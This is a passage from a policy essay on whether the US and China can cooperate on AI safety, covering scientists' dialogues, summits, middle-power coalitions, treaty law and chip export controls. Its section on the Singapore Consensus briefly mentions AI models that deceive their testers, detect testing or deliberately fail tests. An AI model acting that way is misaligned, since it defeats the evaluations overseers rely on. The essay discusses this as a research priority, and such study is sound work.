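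No public document shows that the negotiators used any of this work, and governments could have thought of a hotline without scientists. But some of the same Tsinghua experts advise the Chinese government, and Chinese officials would have found it easier to accept an idea from Bessent if they had already heard it from their own advisers. Most likely, Mythos got the leaders' attention, and the earlier discussions meant that one modest response was ready.

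The governments were selective about which of the scientists' proposals they accepted. They agreed on an incident channel, which does not slow down any company, but not on registration, outside audits, red lines or spending a third of research budgets on safety, all of which would slow companies down.

### Whom the scientists speak for

Scientists disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a leader who wants to ignore Bengio can cite Yann LeCun. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, and has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity. *Safety vs Innovation?* (Daou, 2026) recounts a discussion in which LeCun and Bengio disagreed about how to balance safety and innovation. IDAIS invites people who already take extreme risks seriously, so their agreement does not show what the whole profession thinks.

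The long list of documents can also make that agreement look broader than it is. Bengio co-founded IDAIS, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and signed both public appeals. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang appear on most of the same lists. Because of this overlap, the five dialogues and two appeals are closer to repeated statements by one group than to seven independent confirmations.

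How much this matters depends on the danger. In the calculation above, suppose one adviser tells a leader there is a 90% chance that winning the race would be dangerous, and another says 10%. If the leader averages the two, *q* is 50%, and racing is the better choice however much the two countries trust each other. Disagreement like this could easily decide whether a leader races to build superintelligence, but it can hardly be decisive for cyberattacks, because anyone can check whether a model finds flaws in an operating system. The London group's subject was narrower and less ambitious, but it left scientists much less to disagree about.

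Another doubt is that the Chinese signatories are not independent of the state. Singer and colleagues note that presidents of Chinese universities are generally party officials and that research priorities follow national goals. Fu was a senior diplomat, and the CAICT signatories work for a ministry's institute. An American official could reasonably wonder whether a joint statement reflects the Chinese scientists' own views or a message the Chinese government wants foreigners to hear.

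Some evidence counts against the second reading. Yao told an audience in Shanghai in 2024, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", a message at odds with the government's wish to put AI in every factory. Beijing also didn't need anyone to endorse outside audits of Chinese models or a ban on superintelligence. Singer and colleagues, who know the group well, think its members are genuinely worried.

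The Chinese signatories' closeness to the state also has an advantage. A Chinese scientist with no official connections would be more independent but would have much less chance of reaching the Politburo. The same was true of the Soviet scientists at Pugwash. American officials should therefore treat the Chinese signatures as weak evidence of independent opinion in China and somewhat better evidence of what the leadership will allow its advisers to say. Many American signatories have ties of their own, since they work for companies that profit from the AI race.

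The hardest objection to answer is that the signatories have little power. They cannot withhold chips, pass laws or delay models, and the few who run AI companies have not slowed down alone. Ideas from people without power can reach governments, as the black boxes did, but governments then use the parts that suit them. The scientists seem to have understood this in Beijing in 2024, when they proposed a penalty that only governments could impose, under which countries would lose access to global markets unless an international audit found that their rules met a common standard.

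## How other states have pressed the two powers

Cutting a country off from world markets, as the scientists proposed in Beijing, would take the cooperation of many governments besides the American and Chinese ones. The third premise of the argument for a joint strategy is that other states can make it damaging for the two powers to refuse one. These states have leverage. The European Union is one of the world's three largest markets, a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and together they make up 191 of the UN's 193 members. So far they have mostly relied on hosting meetings, which is easier than using that leverage.

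### Summits and signatures

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A summit's host chooses the guests and drafts the text, and a government that refuses to sign has to do so publicly. Friends of Europe's *AI regulation* describes how unusual it was for China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, to attend a mostly Western event that the American vice president also attended. Britain argued that China's heavy investment in AI made its presence more important.

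Britain persuaded China to join the US, the EU and 26 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to keep meeting. The one practical step came on the second day of the summit, when a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release. Britain left China out of that group.

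Other countries have since hosted three more summits in the series.

| Summit | US signed? | China signed? | What the signatories agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | To recognise the danger and keep meeting |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Yes | No | To work out when a model's risks become severe |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | Yes | To support inclusive and sustainable AI |
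| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | To support voluntary projects |

The United States and China have signed the same statements only when those statements required almost nothing of them. In the Seoul statement, ministers agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous without extra safeguards, which could have led to a shared standard. China attended the meeting but did not sign, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined a separate set of voluntary commitments for companies.

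In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's main document, and neither faced visible consequences. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Britain, which had started the summit series to draw attention to safety, complained that the text was too vague about global governance and said too little about national security. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a meeting focused on signalling commitment to faster AI, with little appetite left for significant regulation.

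A year later, more than 80 countries, including the US and China, signed the New Delhi declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records more specific ideas from a side session. Mathias Cormann, who heads the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), called for coordinated incident reporting that might grow into an international response centre. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described a new AI safety network for Southeast Asia, but warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them, which the summits also lack.

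The Group of Seven (G7) large democracies can press only the United States, since China is not a member. At their summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, the leaders invited the heads of several American AI companies to lunch and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues report that the AI commitments were mostly about protecting children, and that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers. The leaders also discussed sharing information about incidents.

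The best evidence that convening summits has worked comes from China. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised the Bletchley summit's role, and that concern about catastrophic risk had grown in China's AI community since the summit. Bletchley also contributed to the creation of CnAISDA, China's AI safety association, which is stronger evidence than praise.

### Singapore as a go-between

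Singapore has tried to mediate by finding work that both sides want done and can do without either losing an advantage. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met there on 26 April 2025, and their discussions led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

A second meeting in May 2026 produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues. The first edition covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The new one adds preparing society for the failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. It also gives priority to tests that work even when a model can detect that it is being tested, and to safeguards that still work after users alter an open-weight model.

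Bengio and colleagues argue that agreeing on research priorities benefits everyone "at little to no competitive cost". For instance, if a Chinese laboratory learned to detect models that deliberately fail tests, an American company could use the method without putting either side at a disadvantage. Companies seem to accept this reasoning, since the contributors include employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

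Governments are less evenly represented. Two contributors work for China's CAICT, and others work for the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, but nobody is listed from CAISI, the American government's testing centre. Singapore has therefore brought a Chinese state institute and American companies together, but has had less success with the American government.

The consensus also describes itself as "not a policy document". At the New Delhi session, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, explained why a small state might start with research. Such a state cannot set the rules for AI systems made elsewhere, she said, but it can help turn science into policy. She compared this to aviation, where regulators rely on long testing and simulation before deciding how far apart aircraft must be on a runway.

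The comparison holds for problems that nobody has solved, such as controlling a model that deceives its testers. But Bengio and colleagues note that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. In those cases, developers lacked a reason to use them, such as a law or a penalty, and a mediator cannot provide either.

### All 193 members in one room

The UN can put more governments behind a demand than any other body. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. It followed six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for controls on autonomous weapons and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries.

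A large majority in the UN General Assembly cannot bind either country. It puts more pressure on the United States than on China, but the United States is less inclined to listen, which limits the effect. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel and later sent only an adviser to Geneva. China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI and can usually count on many developing countries to support it.

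In the consultations, governments ranked capacity-building above safety, unlike most other groups. This is a deeper problem for the third premise. The ranking shows only what governments want most, not that they oppose safety. A government whose clinics lack reliable internet has good reason to care more about skills and computing power than about whether a model in California deceives its testers.

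Much of the organised demand for AI safety comes from scientists and civil society, who have no votes in the UN General Assembly. Member governments mostly want help with AI, which the United States and China can each provide without the other. If China gave a poor country a data centre, for example, that would meet the country's top priority without bringing the two powers any closer to a joint safety policy.

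The two demands could be combined if the help included the ability to test AI. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank told the New Delhi session that developing countries could learn to defend themselves through exercises in which large technology companies attack their systems. A country with its own testers could also tell Washington or Beijing what was wrong with a model. At a UN technology summit in Geneva the same week, CAICT, a Chinese institute, launched an initiative to pool testing resources worldwide. However, a country that depended on CAICT for its tests might hesitate to publish bad results about Chinese models.

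Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among experts and officials later in July. Participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues. If so, cooperation between the two powers shapes what the Assembly can do, rather than the Assembly pushing them to cooperate. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

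### Europe's market

The EU can set conditions for selling to about 450 million people. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If OpenAI and Alibaba both had to meet these conditions, they would share a standard that the US and China had not negotiated.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both sides of a dispute about whether the EU's AI rules would lead companies to change their models or only their paperwork for Europe. Europe's data protection law spread abroad because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply and saw no point in running a second, weaker version elsewhere. Sceptics argue that AI is different, because a company can sell the same model everywhere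 and write a longer safety report for Europe. Others argue that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models concerns safety measures in the models themselves, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

Both can be right, depending on the duty. If Europe required a developer to remove pathogen-making instructions from its training data, everyone who used the model would benefit, including people in the United States and China. If it required a 200-page risk assessment, perhaps only the European regulator would read it.

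A company can also withhold its models from a market. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models denied rights to individuals and companies based in the EU, and the Chinese company Tencent has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from licences for several of its Hunyuan models. These companies gave up some European customers rather than change what they offered elsewhere.

The EU has also become less willing to enforce its timetable. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by 16 months. The delay did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, so it is only limited evidence that the EU is retreating on frontier safety. But it showed developers that pressure on the EU can work.

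Anton Leicht, an AI policy analyst, expects the frontier rules to give way too. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he praises the safety chapter of the code of practice as an effective tool, but argues that a developer that found a rule too burdensome could quickly enlist the American government against it. He also doubts that the code adds enough to California's transparency law to justify the effort. He may be right about a direct confrontation, but the code can still influence companies that would rather comply than fight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it.

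There is less evidence of influence over Chinese developers, since none of the leading ones was among the code's first signatories. Other countries have also created little pressure of their own. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers to evaluate their models, so a government that asked Washington and Beijing for mandatory testing would usually be asking for something it had not required at home.

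### Machines that few countries make

Some states control supplies that the AI industry cannot quickly replace. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, notes that lithography (printing circuits onto silicon) depends on a single supplier. The Dutch company ASML is that supplier for the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of the processors, South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan makes many of the materials.

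The Dutch government could in principle attach safety conditions to ASML's export licences. It might allow the company to sell and service machines only for chip factories whose customers register their largest training runs and let inspectors see the safety tests. A sales ban would work slowly, because existing chips would keep running and existing factories would keep making more, but a maintenance ban would work faster.

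In practice, suppliers have used this power on Washington's behalf. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it risked losing that business to Dutch and Japanese companies. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls this a major diplomatic gamble, which paid off in January 2023 when both countries agreed to join the controls. No supplier is known to have withheld chips or machines to make either power adopt a safety measure.

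The suppliers have good reasons for caution. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in San Diego, so Washington could stop their production too. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also depend on the United States for their defence. Leicht acknowledges that countries in the chip supply chain have leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal".

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, is more willing to use it, and proposes that allied countries pool their chokepoints and bargain with them. But the aim would be access to frontier AI, which might make the race faster. A supplier can make only so many demands at once, and one that had just won access to the newest American models would not want to ask for a delay in their release.

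### Plans for a coalition

A middle power can do little alone, so several writers have proposed that middle powers act together. Their proposals differ mainly in whether the coalition would build its own AI, penalise the two powers or become less dependent on them.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want "bridge powers" to build frontier models together. Members would first combine their data centres, then recruit researchers, share the cost of expert-labelled data and concentrate on a few technical bets. They would sell the resulting models mainly to industries that value reliability. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the largest training run could cost $6.6 billion by 2028, and the computing cluster for it $20.6 billion. Most countries could not afford this alone, but a group could. They also find that 87 of the 100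 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

A successful project would give its members what Abecassis and colleagues call "valuable cards" in negotiations, but it would also add a competitor to the race. In the earlier example, a government that was certain that winning would be dangerous needed at least a 50% chance that the other side would hold back before it was better off holding back too. Suppose Washington has two rivals and sees a 70% chance that each will hold back. If they decide independently, the chance that both do is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so racing becomes the better choice. A third developer that put safety first could still help by showing that safer methods work, but it would need to be far more trustworthy than the other two.

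Conjecture, a London AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI have proposed penalising the powers instead. Their treaty would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of the world's economy and 20% of its population. The members would then:

1. restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and imports of AI services from them
2. set red lines for dangerous AI research, with a penalty attached to each
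3. increase the penalties together, from tighter export controls to sanctions and full economic isolation
4. in the most extreme cases, treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence.

As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow until one of the powers joined and left the other isolated. The EU, Japan and India together would meet both conditions of the threshold. However, all three have joined the American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica, so they would have to turn against a partner they had just chosen.

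Leicht thinks the plan is honest about what it would take to stop the two powers, but unworkable because each member could gain so much by defecting. Washington could offer one member cheap chips and threaten another with tariffs, without having to defeat the whole coalition. The plan would also work less well the longer it took, because a government that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept even severe sanctions for a few years.

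MIRI makes a related argument that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud services could enforce a halt without every country taking part. This reasonably addresses the worry that a small state would build superintelligence alone. But a coalition without the United States would control little of the cloud and few of the chip designs, so the argument works better for an agreement the United States has already joined than for pressuring it to join.

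Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is the most cautious of the three plans and the most detailed about how to begin. A small group of governments and companies would finance a first project around Noetra, a Japanese effort to build AI for robots and factories, and promise to buy the results. Countries would get access in proportion to their contributions. Major spending would require approval from a large majority of members, and other states could join later. The plan does not aim to press either power on safety, and it rejects using the members' position in the chip industry as leverage.

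Even so, the plan warns that Washington might retaliate with conditions on chip sales, tighter cloud contracts or pressure through security ties. Noetra alone will need about 27,500 American chips. The plan's coalition avoids confrontation, so one that demanded limits on American laboratories should expect harsher retaliation.

The plan identifies public purchasing as a form of influence that European governments already have. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, compared with the €10 billion in public money that the EU and its members have offered for large AI data centres. If hospitals and ministries bought only from developers who had passed an independent safety test, American and Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to take it. It would also be harder to portray this rule as foreign control over American AI, because customers are free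 to set conditions on what they buy.

None of these coalitions exists yet. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 where policy specialists hoped Canada might lead one. One adviser said that if the prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Another said that employees of American laboratories privately wanted middle powers to step in. But at Évian that week, Carney had reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

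### Two clubs competing for members

While others drafted plans for a coalition, Washington and Beijing recruited many of the same states. China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026 and promoted open-weight Chinese models as an alternative to American ones. Asia Times (2026) reports partnerships with 28 nations, one fewer than the organisation's 29 signatories, and the difference may be China itself.

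Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were unimpressed by WAICO, noting that it had no Western members and few African ones. Some considered it more of a publicity exercise than a source of clear commitments. Participants thought China had helped other countries more through its free models than through diplomacy.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Singapore, the main mediator between the two powers, has also joined the US-led group. Participants in the July discussion questioned what the initiative offered, since it had no public roadmap.

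Kazakhstan joined both the US-led coalition and China's, as a country should if it wants both powers to keep competing for its support. The United States may try to stop countries from doing this. China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026), citing Reuters, reports a draft American letter to the 35 signatories of June's American-led statement on AI opportunity, warning that countries would lose their place in the US-led coalition if they also joined China's.

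Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that Pax Silica partners had signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. According to the South Korean news site iNews24, the signatories promised to do more to keep sensitive AI technology away from hostile actors, and the Netherlands was due to sign the following week. The Netherlands makes the chipmaking machine that would be most useful in bargaining with the two powers, and by signing it would promise closer cooperation with one of them, the United States.

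Much of this pressure comes from dependence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the 50 top-ranked AI models all come from the United States and China, and that most other countries reach them through cloud services. When the American government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, other countries saw how easily they could lose access, and many Pax Silica members sought reassurance that they would keep it. Without access, a state could lack the best models for defending its networks while criminals used slightly older models to attack them.

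Some states benefit from choosing a side. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites the United Arab Emirates, which became the first foreign partner in Stargate, a huge American data centre project. It also notes that middle powers have not generally sought alliances with each other to gain leverage over the United States and China. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that middle powers could still gain influence through small partnerships built on complementary strengths.

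This competition can make the race worse. In the earlier example, a penalty of one point from other states made a government readier to hold back. Suppose that other states instead reward the leader by buying its models and joining its club, which adds a point. Racing alone is then worth 3 instead of 2, and restraint is at least as good only when:

3*p* ≥ 3*p* + (1 − *p*)

That requires *p* to equal 1, meaning the government would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. The same group of countries can therefore make restraint easier by penalising recklessness, or almost impossible by rewarding success, as the two clubs mostly do.

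Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, also warn that rival G7-led and Chinese-led systems could split technical standards. If half the world tested models by American rules and half by Chinese ones, companies on each side would have customers with an interest in keeping the tests different, which would make a shared standard harder to reach.

### Looking for an effect on the bilateral talks

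The clearest possible case of outside influence is the promise about nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024. In September, South Korea had hosted a summit on military AI where about 60 countries endorsed a text calling for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse the text, and Xi then accepted a similar principle from Biden in Lima. The summit may have made the idea familiar in Beijing, but human control was already American policy, so the promise probably resulted more from American diplomacy.

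Much the same happened with the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military action. In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign the declaration from a follow-up summit in Spain on military AI. Nine months later, if Bessent's account is right, their presidents privately agreed on part of the same subject. The two governments may be more willing to make such promises to each other than to a larger group of countries, perhaps because they can then control the wording and who gets the credit.

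The Bletchley summit may well have helped bring about the Geneva talks of May 2024. Two weeks after the summit, Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to hold the talks, and their officials had just negotiated a common description of AI's dangers. But the two governments were already preparing the Woodside meeting before the summit, and they could have put AI on the agenda without Britain's help because they wanted to repair relations.

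The incident channel of September 2026 resembles several earlier proposals. In New Delhi, Cormann recommended incident reporting. The G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus listed shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks. In March, Chatham House (2026) suggested back channels like the "red phones" of the Cold War. Other countries and their experts helped make the idea respectable.

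However, other states do not seem to have attached any penalty to refusal. No government is known to have threatened to withhold a purchase, vote or contract from either power if it did not set up a channel. The result also served other countries poorly. Brazil, for example, would learn of a warning sent over the channel about an attack on its banks only if Washington or Beijing chose to pass it on.

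Schwab and colleagues summarise an alternative explanation from Chatham House, that meaningful global coordination would become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Claude Mythos was a warning rather than a crisis, but the talks followed soon after it. This timing fits the Chatham House explanation better than one based on outside pressure, which had produced no talks in the previous two years.

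Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators think Washington sought talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China signed up its 28 partners on 17 July. On this account, the partners mattered because the two powers were competing for them, regardless of what the partners wanted on safety. The dates do not fit well, since Trump said he and Xi had already discussed AI in May. Another commentator, Chen Xia, thought Trump mainly wanted a success before the November elections.

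After Shenzhen, Gideon Rachman was blunter about the limits of outside influence. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he wrote that smaller nations were already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI would make this worse.

Britain will have another opportunity to convene the two powers when it takes over the presidency of the Group of 20 after the Miami summit. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain should use the presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the support of both the United States and China. Unlike the G7, the G20 includes China, but it works by consensus, so either power could block any text more demanding than the New Delhi declaration.

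## Why the promises are not binding

Even if Britain got the United States and China to sign a stronger text at the G20, it would bind them only if they intended it to. The fourth premise of the argument for a joint strategy is that the two governments can make their promises hold. Governments traditionally do this by giving promises legal force, but none of the American and Chinese promises about AI has any.

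### What a binding promise needs

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the main rules, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that the signed minutes of a meeting between Gulf foreign ministers were binding, although Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude a treaty. Whether a document on AI is a treaty therefore doesn't depend on its title, its length or the rank of the people who issue it.

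To be binding, the text also has to create a duty. For example, "Neither side will allow the release of a model that has failed the agreed test" would create one. Nobody could break a statement like "The two sides recognise the importance of safe AI", so it would create no duty.

Each government then has to consent in the way its own constitution requires. An American president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present approve it, which means 67 votes if all 100 attend. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both. Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

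American law also allows binding agreements that are easier to make than treaties. Congress can approve an agreement by a simple majority in each house, and the president can make some agreements alone, as John F. Kennedy's government did when it set up the hotline with Moscow. But a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way. Trump could probably make the incident channel binding on his own, but not a ban on a class of autonomous weapons.

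In China, the State Council negotiates treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's yearly sessions, decides by simple majority whether to ratify the important ones. The Communist Party's leaders settle the question before the vote, so they can have a treaty ratified quickly or delay it indefinitely. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and still has not ratified it.

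A binding promise also needs a penalty for breaking it. If one party seriously breaches a treaty, the other may suspend it or leave. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so a judgment against either is unlikely. For countries this powerful, the main penalty is losing what the other side gave in return, which is very little if the other side only promised to exchange views.

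| Promise | Agreed text | Specific duty | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (Lima, 2024) | Matching sentences in separate summaries | Fairly clear, but only for the final decision | Embarrassment |
| AI dialogue (Washington, 2026) | Near-identical sentences | Hold the next round by or in November | Embarrassment |
| Incident channel (Washington, 2026) | Near-identical sentences | Open a channel, but not report anything | Embarrassment, and perhaps no more warnings from the other side |
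| Humans involved in major military action (Shenzhen, 2026) | None; American account only | Unclear | Almost nothing for China |
| "Minimum guardrails" (Shenzhen, 2026) | None; Trump's remarks only | None | Nothing |

Neither government has put any of these promises to its legislature, and often only one side has announced them. In May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry said that Trump and Xi had agreed to start government talks on AI, but the White House had made no formal announcement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

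A government can occasionally bind itself without a shared text. In 1974 the ICJ held that France had a legal duty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had publicly said it would stop and had shown that they meant to be bound. Biden and Xi probably didn't bind their governments this way in Lima. They "affirmed the need" for human control, which is closer to stating a belief than accepting an obligation.

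### Rivalry

On 29 September 2026, four days after the White House announced the AI dialogue, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. According to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, he said cooperation would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. He said the United States was leading and he wanted to "keep it that way". His government had just agreed to an exchange of views, which he presumably did not count as working together.

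He had explained the problem more fully in a May interview with Fox News, which Geopolitechs reproduces. He said he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other". In September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, similarly warned that heavy regulation would mean losing the race to China.

Their worry is reasonable, because it is difficult to write a limit that doesn't favor one competitor. If the two governments capped the size of training runs, a cap above what Chinese companies can now afford would slow only the Americans. A lower cap would slow both, but American companies would keep the better models they had already trained, and Chinese negotiators would be giving up their chance to catch up.

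The best reply is to begin with promises that do not affect who leads in AI. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in AI safety talks without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. That argument supports a promise to exchange methods for keeping terrorists from misusing a model, but not a promise to delay a release. Promises to delay most need legal force because each side would be tempted to break them.

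American voters may be more open to restraint on AI than their president. KSL cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September in which 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Answers to polls like this can change quickly once a question mentions China, though.

### What each side suspects

Many people in Beijing think that AI safety talks are a way to hold China back. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned of this before the September talks. In his July speech calling for human control of AI, Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that would include China, but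 he also wanted Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales. The state-run Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News.

American behaviour lends these critics some support. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that Anthropic included no Chinese institution in its scheme for repairing software with Claude Mythos, and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. They also quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the talks to produce agreements that "place some constraints on China's development of AI". McGuire would also accept constraints on American AI, but he describes only those as "modest".

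In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's Commerce Ministry called this an abuse of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In the same statement, the ministry asked Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue. Beijing evidently wanted the talks to continue, but it also seemed to see them as a place to complain about sanctions.

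Official Chinese opinion on AI cooperation is mixed. A week before the September summit, Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026) called cooperation an imperative and argued that no country could deal with the risks alone. Days earlier, the newspaper had attacked Amodei's plan. Its editors seem to want cooperation, but not on terms written by an American company.

Many officials in Washington expect China to sign an agreement and then ignore it. Their best evidence comes from outside AI. At the White House in September 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the disputed Spratly Islands, where it later installed missiles. During that visit, he and Barack Obama also promised that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security company FireEye found far fewer Chinese intrusions by mid-2016, but the decline had begun a year before the promise.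 By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

Making a promise legally binding does not guarantee that a country will keep it. The US-China trade agreement of January 2020 had legal force and a procedure for disputes. In it, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years, but the economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought only 58% of the total it had committed to. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall.

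The current American complaint is that Chinese companies copy American AI models by training on their answers, a technique called distillation. Bessent said in July that the administration was finding evidence of this, according to Asia Times. The accusation increases distrust, but it is poor evidence that China would break a safety promise, because China never promised to prevent distillation.

Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. Even if Beijing sincerely promised that its companies would test their models, half of them might still not do so.

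Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that each side could be confident the other was also constrained. Arms control has often worked this way between governments that deeply distrusted each other. But this depends on whether each side could see the other's warning signs, which is much harder with software than with missiles.

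### Chips and the talks

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Washington already limited which chips China could buy, but Chinese companies could still rent the restricted ones in data centres abroad. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that such chips were not for sale to "our foremost enemy".

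The rule covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms restrictions, which includes China. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the threshold for certain data-centre access as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip since 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training.

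China's Commerce Ministry said the next day that the restrictions departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi still met Trump two days later and called for closer coordination on AI risks. Export controls have not stopped the leaders from talking about safety, but they may have made officials less willing to do the detailed follow-up work.

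People who want both controls and safety talks usually recommend keeping them separate. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude chips from the dialogue, and they oppose trading better chips for Chinese limits on open models. McGuire wants tighter controls and says they need not prevent cooperation on safety. Thorbecke also opposes trading chip access for promises about cross-border dangers, and wants the talks kept apart from the rest of the two countries' economic competition.

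The earlier example of the race shows why the two governments may see this differently. When racing alone is worth 2, either side will hold back if it sees at least a 50% chance that the other will too. Suppose that chip controls slow China down. If the United States holds back and China races, the Americans lose less, so their 0 rises to one half, and a chance of one third is enough for them. But if China holds back and the Americans race, China falls further behind, so its 0 might drop to −1. China then holds back only when:

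3*p* − (1 − *p*) ≥ 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

That requires *p* to be at least two thirds. In this invented case, the controls make restraint safer for Washington but riskier for Beijing, so Amodei can sincerely see them as part of a plan for slowing down while Chinese officials see them as a reason to speed up.

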